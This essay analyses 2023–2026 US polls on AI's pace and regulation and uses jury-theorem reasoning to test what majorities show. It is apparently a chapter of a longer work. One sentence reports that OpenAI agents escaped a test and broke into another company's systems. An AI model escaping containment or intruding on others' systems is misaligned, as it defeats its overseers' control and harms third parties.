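On 24–28 September the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI technology in the United States is developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and roughly a quarter thought the pace was about right. The margin of error was 2.9 points.

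From 9 to 13 October, ABC News, *The Washington Post* and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. Asked about possible harms, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 33% a high risk of human extinction.

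Two online polls by YouGov found public support for caution about AI. YouGov (2026) reports that in its poll for *The Economist* on 9–11 May, 71% said AI was advancing too fast and 2% too slowly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on the other poll, of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, which found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but want to slow development rather than stop it.

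The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) tested how much wording affects support for federal oversight of AI. AIPI is a non-profit that advocates "a more cautious path", according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, so it has a stake in the result. On 10–11 June it surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels. In AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), support across eight wordings ranged from 59% for national-security testing of the most capable models to 78% for mandatory safety standards when the only alternative was no regulation.

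Opinion elsewhere can be very different. A column in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, *الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الشرق والغرب* ("Artificial intelligence between East and West"), cites a 2026 survey in which 85% of respondents in China and 80% in India thought AI products did more good than harm. The figure was 50% in Japan, 38% in the United States, and similarly low in Britain, France and the Netherlands.

Advocates mostly cite such majorities as a mandate. When an AIPI poll in August 2023 found that 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI down, Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* argued that policymakers should know what their constituents want. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) warns lawmakers who side with the industry that public opinion is against them. But the memo also claims that opinion has hardened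 as AI companies' "recklessness and abuses have become more evident". This treats the majority as a response to the companies' conduct, and so as evidence that the conduct is bad. A mandate requires only an accurate count of what people want, but a majority used as evidence has to pass the checks.

### Does "too fast" have a correct answer?

A car is too fast if it exceeds the speed limit. AI has no speed limit, so "too fast" has a correct answer only if somebody says what AI is outrunning. Respondents could have had at least four standards in mind:

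- AI is developing faster than safety research or the law, which is a claim that could be false.
- It is changing jobs faster than workers can retrain, which is also checkable, though the evidence will take years to arrive.
- It is developing faster than the respondent expected. In a March poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority said this.
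- It is developing faster than the respondent would like, which reports a preference and can't be mistaken about AI.

Nobody asked respondents which they meant. The nearest evidence comes from Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), which reports that 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high or very high. Pew then asked those people for their main reason. The most common was that AI erodes human abilities and connections (27%), followed by its effect on accurate information (18%) and doubts about whether people can control it (17%). So just under 10% of Americans (17% of 57%) both rated the risks as high and gave control as their main reason. A majority can therefore rate AI's risks as high without a majority believing in the danger that question A describes.

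An official who wants evidence about the world should replace "too fast" with a claim that events can prove true or false, such as "AI companies will release a system that can help a beginner make a dangerous virus before any law requires them to test for that ability". A poll on that claim might produce a very different split from 64 to 36.

### Judgment, mood or party cue?

People can give a considered answer even to a vague question. If respondents had thought about the pace of AI, their answers should stay fairly stable when the wording changes, and to some extent they do. AIPI's respondents chose between three policies, presented in pairs.

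| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

These answers form a consistent ranking, with standards first, a temporary ban second and no regulation last. Pairwise votes guard against the problem shown in the first step, where a pollster can change the winner by merging options. But AIPI still wrote the options. Its standards would prevent AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, while its no-regulation option left all responsibility for illegal use with users. People who reject that no-regulation option might accept a milder one.

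Other answers look more like a mood. In the ABC poll, 42% thought AI was good for society, but 50% thought it was good for them personally. Both answers could be right, since someone may gain from a chatbot that puts other people out of work. But people know their own lives first-hand and society mostly through the news, so the gap may also reflect the news coverage they have in common.

The number of firm opinions depends on whether people may decline to give one. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults ended on 20 September, about three weeks before the ABC poll began. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society and 11% a positive one, while the other half were unsure or didn't answer. In the ABC poll nearly everyone chose between good and bad. If the two questions measured the same thing, about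 49 points moved out of the unsure or unanswered group, 31 to "good" and 18 to "bad". The wordings differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many respondents settle on an answer when the interviewer asks for one.

Party loyalty may explain part of the AP-NORC result. In an Economist/YouGov poll of 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In September the AP-NORC figures were 76% and 54%, so the gap had grown from 5 points to 22. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that President Trump had by then argued against a slowdown, saying China would gain an advantage. The wider gap fits the fourth step's account of votes that express loyalty. But the two pollsters worded their questions differently, and CBS found in the same month that views did not closely follow party. The 54% of Republicans who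 said "too quickly" were also disagreeing with their president, so loyalty to him can't explain their answer.

The polls also show signs of self-interest. The Okaz column cites a 2026 American survey in which 60% of households earning more than $200,000 expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 26% of those earning less than $50,000. Both groups may be right about themselves. This is an example of the fourth step's case, in which voters answer a question about their own interests and tell the official little about anything else.

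### Odds of 73,000 to 1

Suppose the official ignores all this and applies Condorcet's model. "Too fast" has a correct answer, 1,000 respondents err independently, and each is right with probability 0.51. Of these, 640 say "too fast" and 360 don't. (A thousand is a fair stand-in for the AP-NORC sample. A simple random sample of about 1,140 people would have the same margin of error, because weighting the answers to match the population costs precision.)

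By the first section's rule, each vote of margin multiplies the odds by 0.51/0.49, or about 1.041. The 280-vote margin multiplies them by (0.51/0.49)^280, or about 73,000. Someone who began by giving "too fast" one chance in a thousand should end up nearly 99% sure of it.

By this rule only the margin in votes counts. A 64% majority multiplies the odds by about 3 in a poll of 100 people and by 73,000 in a poll of 1,000. In a poll of 10,000, a majority of only 51.4% would have the same effect as the 64% majority in the poll of 1,000, because the margin is 280 votes in both. From this, Christian List concluded in 2004 that requiring a two-thirds majority makes little sense as a safeguard against error on this model, and that requiring a set margin in votes would make more sense.

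The result follows from the assumptions, but the poll shows that the assumptions are false. If every respondent is right with probability 0.51, then about 510 of the 1,000 should say "too fast" if that answer is correct, and about 490 if it isn't. Chance typically moves the count by about 16. A count of 640 would occur less than once in a quadrillion polls even if "too fast" is correct, and still more rarely if it isn't. The figure of 73,000 is the ratio of two probabilities that are both close to zero. It is sensible to reject a model that makes the observed result almost impossible whichever answer is true.

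The extinction question leads to the same conclusion. In the ABC poll, 33% saw a high risk of extinction, so 67% chose a lower rating or didn't answer. If the official counts those as votes against "high", then 1,000 respondents split 330 to 670, and at p = 0.51 the odds are about 800,000 to 1 that the risk is not high. Anyone who uses the first calculation to prove that AI is moving too fast must also accept this one. The two results are compatible, because AI might be moving too fast for workers and still pose little risk of extinction. But a survey of people who mostly can't say how a chatbot works shouldn't make anyone that sure of either.

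The third step's cap on reliability gives a more believable figure. If shared evidence misleads on 30% of questions, a majority of any size multiplies the odds by at most about 2.3. An official who starts at a probability of 5% moves to about 11%, and one who starts at 50% moves to 70%.

### Two readings of 64%

A simpler way to explain a 64% share is to assume that p is 0.64 rather than 0.51. But another value of p fits the share equally well.

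| | "Too fast" is correct | "Too fast" is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a respondent is right | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Chance that a respondent says "too fast" | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Expected count out of 1,000 | 640 | 640 |

Most people polled may favour AI caution because they have seen the truth, or because they have made the same mistake. The poll result would be exactly the same in both cases, so it isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

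Telling the two readings apart requires information from outside the poll about how often 64% of the public is right on such questions and how often only 36% is. In the track record imagined in the second step, the share of the public that is right averages 54%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, so a share of 64% is about 1.3 times as common as a share of 36%. The poll would then multiply the official's odds by about 1.3, and an 86% majority would multiply them by about 2.

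This reverses List's result that the number of votes matters and the percentage doesn't, which assumes p is fixed in advance. If p is unknown, the percentage matters a little, and the number of votes hardly matters beyond a few hundred respondents.

Asking respondents how sure they are would not settle the matter. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70% called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024, yet most respondents to the second step's Searchlight survey misunderstood how ChatGPT works. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, based on a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, concluded that using AI seems to raise people's confidence much faster than their knowledge.

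### Does public worry add anything to expert warnings?

As noted in the third step, a public majority may largely repeat what experts have said. If so, an official who has already adjusted her estimate for the experts' warnings would count them twice if she adjusted it again for the majority's view.

Two polls suggest that she would be. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and 55% said a slowdown would be a good thing. At least 24% of respondents must have said both, so between 44% and 100% of those who favoured a slowdown had heard that the companies were asking for one. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. People who accept a warning are reporting trust in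 whoever gave it, and the official has already heard this warning herself.

The majority favouring caution, however, predates the latest warnings. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports an Axios Harris poll that asked whether companies should get AI right even if that meant slower progress. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that seeks limits on advanced AI, asked about slow, heavily regulated development. The table lists both with the other polls on the pace of AI development.

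| Date | Reported in | Caution | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Vox | 72% prefer slowing down | 8% prefer speeding up |
| May 2025 | The Daily Beast | 77% get it right, even if slower | 23% advance quickly, despite errors |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Nearly 75% slow and heavily regulated | Not comparable |
| February 2026 | Pew Research Center | 63% too quickly | 2% too slowly |
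| May 2026 | YouGov | 71% too fast | 2% too slow |
| September 2026 | The Straits Times | 55% slowing is good | 13% slowing is bad |
| September 2026 | Labow | 64% too quickly | 8% too slowly |

The polls' questions differ too much for the official to draw conclusions from a change of a few points. The polls do show that a large majority favoured caution in 2023, and that it didn't grow much in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems, or in September, when company leaders called for a slowdown. Polls that repeat the same question suggest the same. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who saw a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change small enough to be sampling error. Gallup found that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026.

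The September warnings therefore can't have created the majority, but earlier ones might have. Before the August 2023 poll, an open letter in March had called for a six-month pause, and in May hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, nevertheless read the poll as a sign that popular and elite opinion were diverging, since the public was more cautious than the people building the technology.

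Steady poll results also have a drawback. If about two-thirds of the public would have said "too fast" whatever happened in the summer of 2026, their saying so in September is no evidence about what happened. Public worry adds information only if it responds to evidence that the experts lack or have ignored. To see how much this matters, suppose an expert warning is right 84% of the time and the public's own judgment 70% of the time, as in the fifth step's comparison. Suppose also that the public repeats the experts on some share of questions and judges for itself on the rest.

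| How often the public repeats the experts | Chance that the warning is right once the public agrees |
|---|---|
| Never | 92% |
| Half the time | 87% |
| Nine times in ten | 85% |
| Always | 84% |

If the public usually repeats what the experts say, its agreement with them adds almost no evidence. Its disagreement would still count for as much as it did in the fifth step, because people who normally follow a source must have had some other reason to depart from it. A poll that contradicted the experts would therefore give the official more evidence than the polls she has.

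The public is most likely to have evidence of its own about jobs. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% in 2025 to 75% in 2026, and people of that age are the ones applying for junior posts. But they may be relying on shared stories. Tech Trenches' *Everyone Hates AI. Half of Them Use It*, a software manager's blog post, reports that American employers had blamed AI for 121,401 job cuts in 2026 by the end of October, about one in five of all job cuts. The author suspects that some employers blamed AI because it sounded good in a press release.

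The public has little first-hand evidence about AI catastrophe, and comparisons between countries suggest that its mood depends on other things. According to the Okaz column, the median researcher in a recent survey of AI experts gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar loss of control, and researchers educated in Asia saw more risk than those educated in North America or Europe. But people surveyed in China and India are far more cheerful about AI than Americans are. The column, drawing on a writer named Frey, explains that AI competes with expensive human expertise in rich countries and supplies expertise that poorer ones never had. A London lawyer and a rice farmer who has never met an agronomist may both be right about what AI will do for them. But whether AI will cause a catastrophe doesn't depend on where they live, and these differences in mood don't help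 to predict it.

### What the polls do show

The polls are much stronger as evidence of what Americans want. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, which carries the ABC poll in full, reports that two-thirds of respondents, and 54% of Republicans, said the federal government is not doing enough to regulate AI. Hardly any of the doubts about competence affect this figure, since people don't need to understand AI to know that they want more rules for it. But the figure doesn't show which rules a government should write. People also doubt that politicians will write them well, and about half trust neither party to handle AI.

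The polls also show which aims people put first. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. In a Gallup survey reported by Vigers and Lall in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But when asked to choose between safety and speed, 80% would keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% would put speed first.

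They also have a view on who should judge the facts. In the same survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release, compared with 48% who wanted the government to do it and 37% who wanted each company to. This is close to the division of labour in the eighth step.

The official most needs to know how much risk the public will tolerate, but the polls show only the direction of its preferences. Most respondents would accept some delay in return for more safety, and most would prefer rules to a ban. The polls don't measure how much delay they would accept, or how small a risk would be small enough. David Byler, a pollster quoted in Mountain Media News' *Most Americans want government to regulate artificial intelligence*, gives a reason to distrust the size of the majorities. Most people don't work in AI, so they see no downside for themselves in restricting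 it. Their support is therefore weak evidence of what they would give up for safety. The 80% who put safety rules before speed may include some who would pay $50 a year for them and others who would pay $5,000, and the official can't tell how many there are of each until a pollster asks about specific amounts.
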